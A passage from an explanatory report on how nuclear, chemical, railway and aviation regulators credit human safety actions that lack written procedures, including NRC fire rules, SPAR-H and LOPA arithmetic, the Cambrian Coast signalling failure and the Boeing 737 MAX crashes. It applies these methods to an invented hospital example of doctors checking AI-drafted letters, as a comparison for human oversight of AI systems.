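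NRC inspectors examined the new arrangement in spring 1997 and were concerned about the hardest case, in which the valve between the tank and some of the pumps failed to close by itself. The procedures included extra steps for that failure, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce it, so the crews whose performance supported the new time limit had never been timed doing those steps. The company had also ignored plausible operator mistakes and relied on restarting pumps shortly after stopping them, which the pumps' suppliers advise against.

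At Salem, the NRC found the change inadequately justified even though a written procedure covered the failure that worried the inspectors. The company later revised the procedures so that operators could complete the switch without interrupting the flow, and confirmed on the simulator that every crew could make the switch well within the time available. The NRC accepted this solution. The company and the NRC already knew that the task with the missing evidence was important. In 1995, both the company's risk study and an NRC report had identified the switch as one of the plant's most risk-significant operator actions.

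### Nine subjects of review

When a company wants to credit an operator action, the NRC typically reviews at least nine things:

1. The specific actions that operators must take.
2. Any harsh conditions they may have to work in.
3. The routes they will take to and from the work.
4. The written procedure for the action.
5. The training and qualifications that operators need.
6. Any extra staff or equipment they need.
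7. The information that tells the control room whether the action is necessary and whether it has worked.
8. Operators' ability to recover from plausible mistakes, and the time this takes.
9. The importance of the action to the plant's overall risk.

Procedures are the fourth item and training the fifth, though nothing suggests that the items are ranked. A company needs a procedure to answer the fourth item, but even an excellent one would leave eight other items to answer. At the invented hospital, managers answering the seventh item would ask whether the doctor's screen shows enough of the patient's record to reveal a wrong dose. For the eighth, they would ask whether anyone could recall a letter after the doctor had signed it.

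Even good answers to all nine questions may not be enough. Under an industry standard that the NRC uses, operators may perform a safety-related action only if a single mistake in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. The NRC also expects a company that temporarily replaces an automatic action with a human one to repair the automatic system promptly. It does not accept human action as a substitute for automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits.

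However, a new human task does not always need prior approval. One company added operator steps to the system that takes samples after an accident, and the NRC decided the change raised no unreviewed safety question. A mistake would have had a negligible effect on the consequences of an accident, and the plant had other ways of taking samples.

### How the review depends on risk

In NUREG-1764, the NRC turned this idea into a method for deciding how closely to examine a human action. Its reviewers first assess the whole change to the plant by how much it raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radiation. They then assess the human action by itself, because a company may combine a new human task with better equipment, so that the overall risk falls even though mistakes in the task would be dangerous.

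Two measures describe how much the action matters. Let *R* be the yearly chance of core damage, *R*₁ the chance if operators always failed at the action, and *R*₀ the chance if they never failed:

- Risk achievement worth = *R*₁ / *R*
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*

Suppose that *R* is 10 in a million, *R*₁ is 50 in a million and *R*₀ is 9.9 in a million. The Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.01, because failures of this action account for 1% of the present risk. The risk achievement worth is 5, because the risk would be five times as high if operators could not do the task at all. A company that assumes its operators almost never fail will get a low Fussell-Vesely importance. The risk achievement worth shows how much the plant depends on that assumption, which is why the NRC sets the chance of failure to 100% when it is uncertain about human performance.

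NRC reviewers may adjust the result for factors that the calculation leaves out. They then choose one of three levels of review. A high-risk action gets a detailed examination, including staffing, task analysis, control and display design, procedures, training, tests and later monitoring. Reviewers cover similar ground in less depth for a medium-risk action. For a low-risk action, they mostly check that the risk really is low. A company must still meet Criterion V at every level of review, so even a low-risk action may need written instructions.

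The NRC also considered setting general criteria for how quickly operators could be expected to act and which actions had to be automatic. According to *Item B-17*, the NRC identified the issue in 1978. Its staff assumed in an early assessment that operator error made up 40% of a plant's total risk, and estimated that new criteria would cost $72 million. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements. By then, plants had better training on simulators of their own control rooms, emergency procedures based on symptoms, and individual risk studies, and the staff judged that these improvements together had addressed the concern.

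### Operators in place of fire barriers

The longest dispute over credited operator actions in the US concerned fire. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Operators kept the reactors cool with manual work and temporary wiring, but the NRC's investigators recommended better physical protection. In 1980, the NRC issued detailed rules for plants that already existed. Where the cables or equipment of two backup systems shared a fire area, the company had to use one of three arrangements:

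- a barrier that could resist fire for three hours;
- a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression; or
- a one-hour barrier, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

A company that could not comply could ask for an exemption. The NRC granted many, including some that relied on operators.

In the early 1990s, tests showed that Thermo-Lag, a widely used fire barrier material, did not resist fire for as long as it was supposed to. Years later, inspectors found that some plants had not replaced or upgraded it or separated their cables. Instead, these plants planned to have staff operate equipment by hand if a fire disabled the controls, and they had not asked the NRC to approve this. When the NRC told the industry in 2002 that it was breaking the rules, the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, replied that the approach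 was widespread and that companies had based it on their understanding of past practice and NRC guidance.

The plants may well have had written procedures for many of these actions, but their companies lacked approval for them. The companies shared a belief about the rules that the NRC later said no reasonable reading could support. This belief had spread informally, even though the industry documents its work heavily, and reviewing a plant's own procedures would not have exposed it.

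In March 2005, the NRC proposed to make operator actions a fourth permitted arrangement if the actions met set criteria and the area had detectors and automatic suppression. Its staff had seen from inspections and earlier exemptions that well-analysed actions could give adequate protection, and they wanted to avoid judging many individual requests (NRC, *Fire Protection Program*, 2005).

Both opponents and supporters of nuclear power objected. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group, argued that a person's action was not comparable to a barrier that had passed a standard furnace test. In its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005), the group said the NRC had offered no analysis to support the comparison. It added that the existing rule was meant to keep one set of cables free of fire damage, whereas the new option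 assumed the fire had already destroyed them. NIRS also alleged that the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had replaced physical protection with more than 100 unapproved operator actions. The industry considered automatic fire suppression expensive and often unnecessary, and called the proposed time margin, a factor of two, arbitrary.

The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006. It explained in *Fire Protection Program* (2006) that companies had said they would still need numerous exemptions, for instance where an area had no automatic suppression, so the rule would not have saved work as intended. This explanation does not address the objection from NIRS. Plants could still request exemptions for operator actions, but the NRC ended its lenient enforcement policy after six months.

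### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC kept the criteria it had drafted and published them in NUREG-1852 in October 2007, mainly for staff who review exemption requests. It considers an action feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so under somewhat varying conditions with a high success rate. An action that succeeds in one attempt out of three is feasible but not necessarily reliable.

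The time available runs from the first sign that the action is needed to when harm would occur if nobody acted. In that time, operators have to work out what is wrong, collect their equipment, walk to the right place, do the work and check the result. If they have 30 minutes and a crew takes 18 in a practice run, the action is feasible with 12 minutes to spare. To call it reliable, the company has to show that the 12 minutes would cover problems the practice run left out, such as a locked door, a stiff valve, smoke, fire hoses across the route or an operator who is uncomfortable in breathing apparatus.

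The company should also show that the fire will not disable the instruments, radios and equipment that operators need. It needs enough trained people without counting the fire brigade, who will be fighting the fire. Each action needs a written procedure, and every operator who might have to perform it needs training. The company should periodically have at least one randomly selected crew demonstrate the action as far as conditions allow. The plant should not rely on the action until a demonstration has confirmed the analysis.

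If operators have several hours for a simple task, a brief justification may be enough to meet these criteria. If they have only a few tens of minutes for a complicated one, the NRC acknowledges that its pass-or-fail method may not settle whether the action is reliable. Meeting every criterion does not necessarily satisfy the fire regulations, because the company must also maintain other protection, such as detectors and automatic suppression.

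Companies have used the guide to examine their own plants. In *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's engineers assess its manual actions against the NRC's criteria and include photographs of the equipment and plans of the fire areas, so a reader can see which piece of equipment an operator is supposed to handle. The AI safety cases described earlier gave far less detail when they mentioned human oversight.

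### Skill of the craft

"Skill of the craft" is the nuclear industry's term for tasks that trained workers are expected to do without a step-by-step procedure. In its fire guidance, the NRC allows reliance on this as a limited exception. A procedure must state what operators have to do. It should also explain how and where to do it and with which tools, unless the company can argue that a trained worker would already know.

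The exception therefore covers only the detail within an instruction. A procedure might tell an operator to close a particular valve without explaining how to turn a handwheel, but it could not leave out the instruction to close the valve. The company must argue that the detail is unnecessary, and the NRC offers no list of tasks that qualify.

A procedure can also be too detailed. NRC inspectors check that operators can work the equipment without first studying the procedure at length. Training covers some of what a usable procedure leaves out, including what to do when events do not follow the expected sequence.

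Skill of the craft is also narrower than tacit skill, since it includes tasks such as turning a handwheel, which could be written down but don't need to be. Under the NRC's fire guidance, when a fire causes equipment to malfunction, operators are expected to detect the change on their instruments and diagnose it with the help of a procedure, and they may not act until the procedure calls for it. The guidance does not rely on an experienced operator's feeling that something is wrong to start an action. The informal monitoring in Anthropic's argument would be hard to fit into this scheme, which requires a defined signal and a written response.

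### The British approach

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also insists on written instructions. A standard condition in every nuclear site licence requires the company to ensure that staff follow them in any operation that may affect safety. The main difference is that a British company has to justify the plant in its own safety case, including its claims about what operators will do, whereas the American disputes were usually about a departure from a plant design or rule that the NRC had already settled.

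Under ONR's assessment principles, inspectors expect a company to identify the human actions that safety depends on, analyse the tasks and show that people can perform them reliably enough. The principles set separate expectations for procedures and staff competence, so a well-written procedure cannot make up for untrained staff. ONR also wants designers to minimise dependence on human action. For faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, it expects safety systems to start automatically.

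## How much risk reduction an unwritten action is given in numbers

In the nuclear disputes, the NRC mostly had to decide whether a company could rely on an operator at all. Risk analysts, who estimate how often accidents will happen, can also count an unwritten action but assume it will fail more often than a written one. They do this with the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a task when it is needed. A probability of 1 gives the action no credit for reducing risk. At 0.1, the person fails once in ten attempts, so the action cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

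### SPAR-H and the missing procedure

Many American analysts use a method called SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, dates from 2005. An analyst works as follows:

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do), action (doing it) or both.
2. Start from a base probability of failure, which is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.
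3. Rate eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and the way the organisation works.
4. Multiply the base by a factor for each rating. A normal condition has a factor of 1, a bad one has a higher factor, and a few good ones have factors below 1.
5. Add the two results if the task involves both diagnosis and action.

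The factors for procedures are among the largest in the method.

| State of the procedure | Factor | Chance of failure in action | Chance of failure in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Available but poor | 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Incomplete | 20 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Not available | 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Suppose an operator has to close a valve by hand. She knows it needs closing, but there is no procedure, and everything else is normal. The analyst multiplies the usual failure probability, 0.001, by 50 to account for the missing procedure and gets 0.05, or one failure in 20 attempts. The action still cuts the risk by a factor of 20, compared with 1,000 if there were a procedure.

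If the operator also has to work out that the valve needs closing, and no procedure helps her do so, the analyst adds an error probability of 0.5 for the diagnosis. The total is 0.55, compared with 0.011 if adequate procedures covered both the diagnosis and the action. Under SPAR-H, a missing procedure therefore raises the error probability far more when someone must first notice a problem, as is usually the case in human oversight of an AI system.

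Skill makes up for only part of this. A highly experienced operator has a factor of 0.5, which lowers the error probability for the action from 0.05 to 0.025. SPAR-H also has no separate rating for a dependable informal practice, so a crew that always closes the valve the same way and a crew that has never discussed it both count as having no procedure. The analyst could credit the first crew for good working practices, but that factor is also 0.5 for an action, so the result would still be more than ten times the base value.

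Multiplying the factors can produce an impossible number. With no procedure (50), a highly complex situation (5) and high stress (2), the probability of a failed diagnosis would be 0.01 × 500, or 5. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, the analyst therefore applies a correction, where *B* is the base and *F* is the product of the factors:

Human error probability = (*B* × *F*) / (*B* × (*F* − 1) + 1)

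The corrected result is 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83. In those conditions, an unwritten diagnosis earns almost no credit.

### Recovery actions in the nuclear risk standard

SPAR-H gives a number for an action but does not cover whether the action belongs in the analysis. A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) addresses this question for recovery actions at US nuclear plants. These are actions in which operators restore something that has failed or do its job in another way, for example by connecting a different pump.

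In its 2009 edition, the standard allowed an analyst to credit a recovery action only if four conditions held at the plant in question:

- A procedure existed and the crew's training had included the action, or the analyst justified the absence of either or both.
- The operators had a cue, such as an alarm, that would alert them to the need for the action.
- The analyst had considered the conditions that affect performance, such as the time available and the complexity of the task.
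- The plant had enough people to carry out the action.

The analyst also had to account for any link between the recovery action and other human failures in the same accident. For instance, a crew that has misread the situation once may well misread it again.

The first condition is weaker than the written-procedure standard. If there is no procedure, the analyst must explain why the action deserves credit anyway, and could cite the workers' ordinary skills. The standard doesn't fix how much to reduce the credit, so the reduction depends on the method and the analyst. Suppose that a chain of equipment failures would damage the core twice in a million years if operators never recovered from it. Core damage would then be expected once in ten million years at a human error probability of 0.05, but once in a million years at 0.5.

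According to ANS, the 2024 edition expanded the requirement on recovery credit and the one on performance conditions, and made only minor changes elsewhere.

The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* describes an approach in which other specialists review a plant's risk assessment so that NRC staff can concentrate on its key assumptions and the concerns those specialists raised. If the specialists do not question the reasons for crediting an unwritten action, and the plant has not listed the action as a key assumption, the NRC may never look at it closely.

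### A human response as a protection layer

Chemical companies usually work with rounder numbers. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often something will start it, and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a fault would overfill a fuel tank once every ten years. The operator's response to an alarm fails with a probability of 0.1, and an automatic valve fails with a probability of 0.01. The tank would then overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

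The analyst may also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that the spilt fuel ignites or that someone is nearby. The analyst then compares the result with a target, and if the risk is too high, the company needs another safeguard or a better one. Because the figures are multiplied, an error in one changes the result by the same factor. If the operator in this example should not be credited with reducing the risk, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

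A human response receives full credit only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. To be effective, the alarm must sound, and the operator must understand it and have the time and equipment to stop the flow. To be independent, the alarm must not share a sensor with the system whose failure caused the trouble. Ideally, the person who responds is also not the person whose mistake started it.

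Writing the action down helps meet the demand for auditability. A company that claims 0.1 is predicting what operators will do on every shift for years, including operators it has not yet hired. An auditor can compare a written alarm response with training records, alarm tests and what operators do in a drill. If the response is an unwritten habit, she can still ask operators what they would do, but she has no agreed version to compare their answers with and may not learn that the habit has changed.

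### What reviewers found after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, and the vapour exploded. The official investigators called for more reliable protection against overfilling. Companies with similar depots then sent layers of protection analyses of their tanks to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

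*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies for HSE, seven of them in detail. The companies usually assumed a 0.1 chance that an operator would fail to respond to an alarm. They took the figure from a table in BS EN 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, without justifying it or giving evidence from their own sites. The table suggests ranges, and the reviewers wanted each company to show that its value suited its own staff and conditions.

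At 11 of the 15 sites, both main safeguards were alarms that an operator had to act on. Often the two alarms shared a sensor or controller, and the operators were also busy with other tasks. One company declined to credit its staff for monitoring a transfer because the same people had set it up. It did credit them with responding to an alarm, because the alarm gave them a second chance to notice a mistake. The distinction is reasonable, but the company offered nothing to support the 0.1 it chose.

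Dividing human work into small steps could make an accident look almost impossible. One company estimated how often a ship would deliver too much ethanol and overfill a tank:

- 14 deliveries a year;
- a 0.001 chance that the ship carries more fuel than its papers show;
- a 0.001 chance that an outside checker measures the amount wrongly; and
- a 0.1 chance that the tank operator fails to notice while monitoring the transfer.

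The product is 1.4 in a million a year, or once in about 700,000 years. This figure is right only if the failures are unrelated, and the reviewers thought a "reality check" pointed to a problem. If the checker trusts the ship's papers, for example, the first two failures would happen together. The company may also have counted the operator's monitoring twice, since it appears again among the safeguards.

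Another company used HEART, a formal technique that adjusts a basic error rate for site conditions, much as SPAR-H does. It estimated that staff would miscalculate the free space in a tank in 4.8% of 192 transfers a year, or about nine times. Adding other causes, it expected nearly 12 events a year that could lead to an overflow, while the first company expected 0.000235. The sites were different, and the first company had already accounted for the chance that a colleague would catch the mistake. Even so, a gap of about 50,000 times shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's approach. Chambers and colleagues preferred the site-specific study but suspected that its error rates were too pessimistic.

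The second company assessed its safeguards less carefully. It took some of its human error probabilities from a worked example in industry guidance, where the figures were made up only to demonstrate the arithmetic. It also assumed that someone walking round the site every two hours would help detect a spill. A spill that started in the first 90 minutes after a patrol would go unnoticed for at least half an hour, so the patrol's chance of failure was 0.75. The company reduced this to 0.019 by including gas and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed.

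A third company multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together lowered the estimate tenfold. The reviewers advised removing both factors. The emergency procedures were presumably written down, so documentation alone did not justify a reduction.

The reviewers wrote that alarm responses should follow formal, auditable procedures, and they criticised one study for not saying whether its responses did. They still called its figure of 0.19 for the whole safeguard, operator and gauge together, reasonable as a minimum. In another study, they advised treating the supervisor's tasks "with caution" because it also did not say whether the tasks followed such procedures. They did not remove the credit for these actions or say how much to reduce it. They worked only from what the companies had submitted, so some sites may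 have had procedures that their studies did not mention.

Most of the companies' consultants had recommended better automatic protection, and the reviewers supported this because of the weaknesses they had found. An automatic shut-off makes the operator's contribution less important, so the company doesn't need to know that contribution as accurately.

The human figures may be weak partly because control and process safety engineers had to produce them. In a talk on HSE's experience, Chambers (2016) observed that these engineers had been asked to set reliability targets with methods such as LOPA, although many processes relied on operators for critical tasks. The later British guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, includes appendices on applying LOPA to tank overflow and on human factors.

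### Ten letters or eighty

The invented hospital's claim that doctors catch 95% of harmful errors amounts to a human error probability of 0.05. With 200 harmful drafts a month, 200 × (1 − *c*) harmful letters reach patients, where *c* is the share that doctors catch. That is 10 letters if doctors catch 95% and 80 if they catch 60%. Reducing the catch rate by about a third therefore exposes eight times as many patients to an error.

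Methods used in nuclear and chemical plants give widely different figures when applied to the risk reduction from an unwritten action, though they were not designed to estimate it.

| Assumption about the doctors' check | Chance of missing an error | Harmful letters a month |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's claim of 95% caught | 0.05 | 10 |
| The usual figure for a human protection layer | 0.1 | 20 |
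| 60% caught | 0.4 | 80 |
| SPAR-H diagnosis with no procedure | 0.5 | 100 |
| No credit | 1 | 200 |

A strict LOPA analyst would use the bottom row, because the doctors have no written instructions that anyone could audit. A SPAR-H analyst would treat the check mainly as diagnosis and arrive at 100 letters. If the hospital added "Please check this draft before signing" to the screen, the analyst might upgrade the procedure from missing to incomplete, which would lower the estimate to 40. An adequate procedure would lower it to two. The actual number of letters would not fall unless the doctors began to read the drafts differently.

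Even with a good procedure, an estimate of two letters a month may be too optimistic. Only one draft in 50 contains a harmful error, so a doctor's attention may drift as she reads the others. Unlike a control room operator who hears an alarm, she has no signal that something needs attention.

The hospital's 95% also doesn't show whether its checks are independent. Suppose a pharmacist catches 80% of the errors and the doctor catches 75% of the rest. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, which is ten letters a month. But on busy days the pharmacist checks the list after the patient has gone home. If every day were busy, the doctor alone would let 50 letters through each month, and if half were, the average would be 30. The number would be higher still if doctors had come to expect the pharmacist's marks and read unmarked drafts less carefully.

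These catch rates are invented. In a real hospital, the 95% would be an opinion until somebody measured it, for instance by planting known errors in drafts.

### How far to trust the numbers

Boring and Blackman, two researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, acknowledged that the SPAR-H manual did not explain clearly where the method's factors came from. They traced many of them to an older handbook of human error rates for nuclear plants, and reported that the developers had used expert judgement where such sources gave no usable figure. Critics can use this account to examine the factors, but it does not show that a missing procedure makes failure 50 times as likely, rather than 10 or 200.

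Different analysts can also reach different answers. In a 2006 evaluation, the NRC wrote that practitioners had been inconsistent in their human reliability analyses, and that the available methods rested on different assumptions and often gave different results. Analysts at US plants have interpreted one method's recovery factors so differently that their estimates for similar actions varied by orders of magnitude.

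The NRC responded partly with good-practice guidance, which describes what an analysis should contain for its results to represent how operators are likely to perform. The NRC does not expect every analysis to meet every good practice, since some will not apply. Such guidance can make two analysts' work more alike, but they could still agree on a wrong number.

The more direct response is to collect data. For a newer method, called IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC compiled human error data from nuclear operations and simulators, other industries and published experiments. The collection also includes expert judgement, so it reduces the reliance on opinion but doesn't eliminate it. The NRC has also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines several influences on performance. This matters because the effects of bad conditions may not simply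 multiply. For example, an expert may manage almost as well without a written procedure on a quiet day but depend on one under stress.

A rough number can still be useful if the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on it. Chambers and colleagues found this check, called a sensitivity analysis, in only one of the 15 fuel storage studies and recommended it for all of them. If the hospital decided to accept at most 20 harmful letters a month, it would need a catch rate of at least 90%. A trial that put the rate between 92% and 97% would be good enough. If the trial put it between 85% and 97%, the hospital would need more data or another safeguard.

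## Assumptions that designers must pass to operators: railways, aircraft and health software

A hospital can check how often its doctors catch errors in a tool's drafts by planting errors and counting how many they find, but the company that built the tool usually can't, because the doctors work for somebody else. Designers of railway signalling and aircraft have the same difficulty. Their analysis assumes that a signaller or pilot will take some action, but they sell the product to an organisation that may never read that analysis. Its staff can follow every instruction they have and still not take the action the designer assumed.

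Regulators have responded by requiring designers to hand over more of their reasoning in writing. They differ on what designers must hand over and who confirms that the recipient has acted on it.

### Application conditions on the railways

EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic railway signalling, requires a designer's safety case to list the system's application conditions, which are the rules and limits that other people must observe for the safety argument to hold. For example, the maker of a device that detects trains might state that maintenance staff must test it every six months, or that nobody may install it next to a certain kind of power cable.

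A condition may pass through several companies before it reaches the people who have to meet it. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains the standard's three types of safety case. A generic product safety case covers a reusable component, a generic application safety case covers a set of components combined for one type of use, and a specific application safety case covers a single installation. Engineers who build a component into a larger system must either show that the system meets each of the component's conditions or add the condition to their own list. The remaining conditions go to the railway, which has to show that its rules, maintenance and training meet them.

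Suppose a supplier lists 20 conditions. The engineers who design the larger system meet 12 of them, pass on the other 8 and add 3 of their own, so the railway receives 11. An assessor can check that none has been lost, but this check won't reveal a condition that the supplier never thought to list.

The current edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. In some cases, Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, prefers that a company seeking approval for a new vehicle involve the railway that will run it and use that railway's safety management system when preparing the safety case. The railway can then object to unrealistic conditions before they are final.

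### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

On 20 October 2017, a train on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales approached a level crossing at 80 km/h. There was no accident, but the limit was 30 km/h, to give people on the crossing enough warning to get clear.

The line has no trackside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its permitted speed by radio, but that morning it was not sending any of the line's seven temporary speed restrictions. The radio computer had restarted itself the previous evening, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart wiped the temporary restrictions from its memory, and a second computer then had to reload them.

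The specification allowed the system about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but the second computer was not built to that standard. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), relied on a human check to make up the difference. After each restart, signallers compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list and unlocked the system only if the two matched.

The user manual described this check. On the evening of the restart, the signallers' screen showed all seven restrictions in force, matching the printed list, but none had been loaded. The same part of the second computer's software loaded the restrictions and updated the screen, and it had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. The screen therefore kept showing the restrictions from before the restart.

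The check could work only if the screen received its information by a different route from the one that loaded the restrictions. RAIB found no explicit statement of this in the requirements for the system or its software. Ansaldo STS's engineers in France had written the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain had developed the software. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know that the routes had to be separate. One safety requirement was that the screen must always agree with the data in the radio computer, but the test meant to confirm this did not cover a failure of the software connecting the screen to the computer.

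The signallers had an approved instruction, so their check would have met the written-procedure standard. The unstated assumption was about the software, and the people who needed to know of that assumption were programmers in the designer's own company. An analyst of chemical plants might have spotted the problem by asking whether the check was independent of the equipment it tested. People at several fuel depots had failed to ask the same question about their alarms.

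### What RAIB found in the safety documents

The second computer had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo STS had adapted it from equipment for a French high-speed line, and the French client had not asked for a safety case. Hitachi STS later told RAIB that producing one would have been impossible because the equipment used commercially available hardware and software. The Cambrian documents instead argued that the French version was safe and that the changes for Wales had not made it less safe.

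The documents did not mention that the French version was still unfinished at the time. On the French line, track maintenance staff enter the restrictions, and they work in a different place from the signallers, so asking them to check a screen after every restart would have been awkward. Ansaldo STS therefore changed the French radio computer to keep the restrictions in permanent memory, which made the human check unnecessary. It could have installed this better safeguard in Wales too, but considered it unnecessary because it relied on the signallers there to check the screen.

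Lloyd's Register Rail, the project's independent safety assessor, nearly found the gap. It raised a comment in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the French equipment. It closed the comment after Ansaldo STS sent it a review by the French railway, but that review covered the design before the change of memory.

Network Rail, which owns the line, countersigned one of the safety reports and accepted the system. RAIB thought Network Rail should have noticed the shortcomings in the documents, but probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case, or something equivalent, would probably have exposed the fault. This seems plausible, because writing one would have required defining the product's connections to other equipment and the conditions under which it was safe. But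 Ansaldo STS's own hazard analysis had also missed the shared software, and RAIB could not establish why.

There were other signs of trouble. The markers for the restrictions all turned green at once, rather than one at a time as each restriction was loaded, as they did after a normal restart. Signallers had no instruction to watch the markers return, and RAIB found no evidence that anybody noticed. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works. Neither the manual nor the staff's training explained what the message meant.

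A driver eventually found the fault after the human check that the system's designers relied on had missed it. Drivers have to read a weekly notice of speed restrictions and report any that their cab display does not show, but the designers did not rely on drivers remembering the notice. Three trains passed that morning without a report. The fourth driver reported a problem after he had gone through the restriction too fast.

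Network Rail first responded by adding more procedures. After a restart, signallers had to re-enter every restriction by hand and send out a test train. A second restart and an independent check of a data log later replaced these steps. RAIB wanted Hitachi STS to provide a technical solution that would end the reliance on procedures. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, told RAIB that this recommendation was closed, meaning the regulator plans no further action on it. The independent assessor, now called Ricardo, has told RAIB that its revised process makes sure someone identifies and writes down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends.

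### The pilots Boeing assumed

American aircraft manufacturers also have to analyse failures and make assumptions about how the crew will respond. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews these analyses before it certifies an airliner. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how far crews' actual responses could differ from the assumed ones.

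The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. A reading from either of the two sensors was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

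Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US and took part in both foreign investigations, examined that work. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
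- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for the failure.

These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. They led Boeing to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so optimistic assumptions about pilots could lead to a less protective design.

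Pilots already had a written checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it should not. They were to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, use two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor, and trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing expected them to recognise continuous unwanted movement as this failure and use the checklist.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faults that might cause MCAS to act, such as a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. These alerts, which the pilots in the simulator did not face, could lead the accident crews to different checklists.

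Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the crews of the first two flights to encounter the fault also had no description of it. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that employees had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the conditions in which MCAS could operate. Boeing had by then extended the function to lower speeds. Without an accurate description of the system, the FAA group could not judge what pilots needed to know.

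### Three crews and one checklist

The same sensor fault occurred on three flights, and each crew responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew countered several stabiliser movements before the captain used the cut-off switches. When he turned the electric motor back on, the problem returned, so he cut off the motor again. The crew worked through three checklists and completed the flight by trimming manually.

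On the next flight, another crew countered the movements with the switches on the control wheel. MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser checklist and leave the stabiliser's electric motor switched off for the rest of the flight. Four months after that, the same kind of fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The flight data suggest that the crew used the cut-off switches to turn off the motor, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the motor was working again. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft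 dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

Pilots needed to know that MCAS existed, but the Ethiopian crash is evidence that a better description and a more explicit checklist may not be enough. The crew had to identify the fault among several alerts and then carry out the procedure in an aircraft that was already hard to control.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB announcement that the pilots in the two accidents had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. He added that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. This leaves open how much other pilots might have done, but a designer cannot choose which crew will face the failure.

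In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes when operating a particular aircraft system. The NTSB thought better methods had probably been developed since, and it asked the FAA to develop ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to require manufacturers to use them. It also wanted cockpit systems to show pilots more clearly which action to take first.

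### The 2020 law and the guidance that followed

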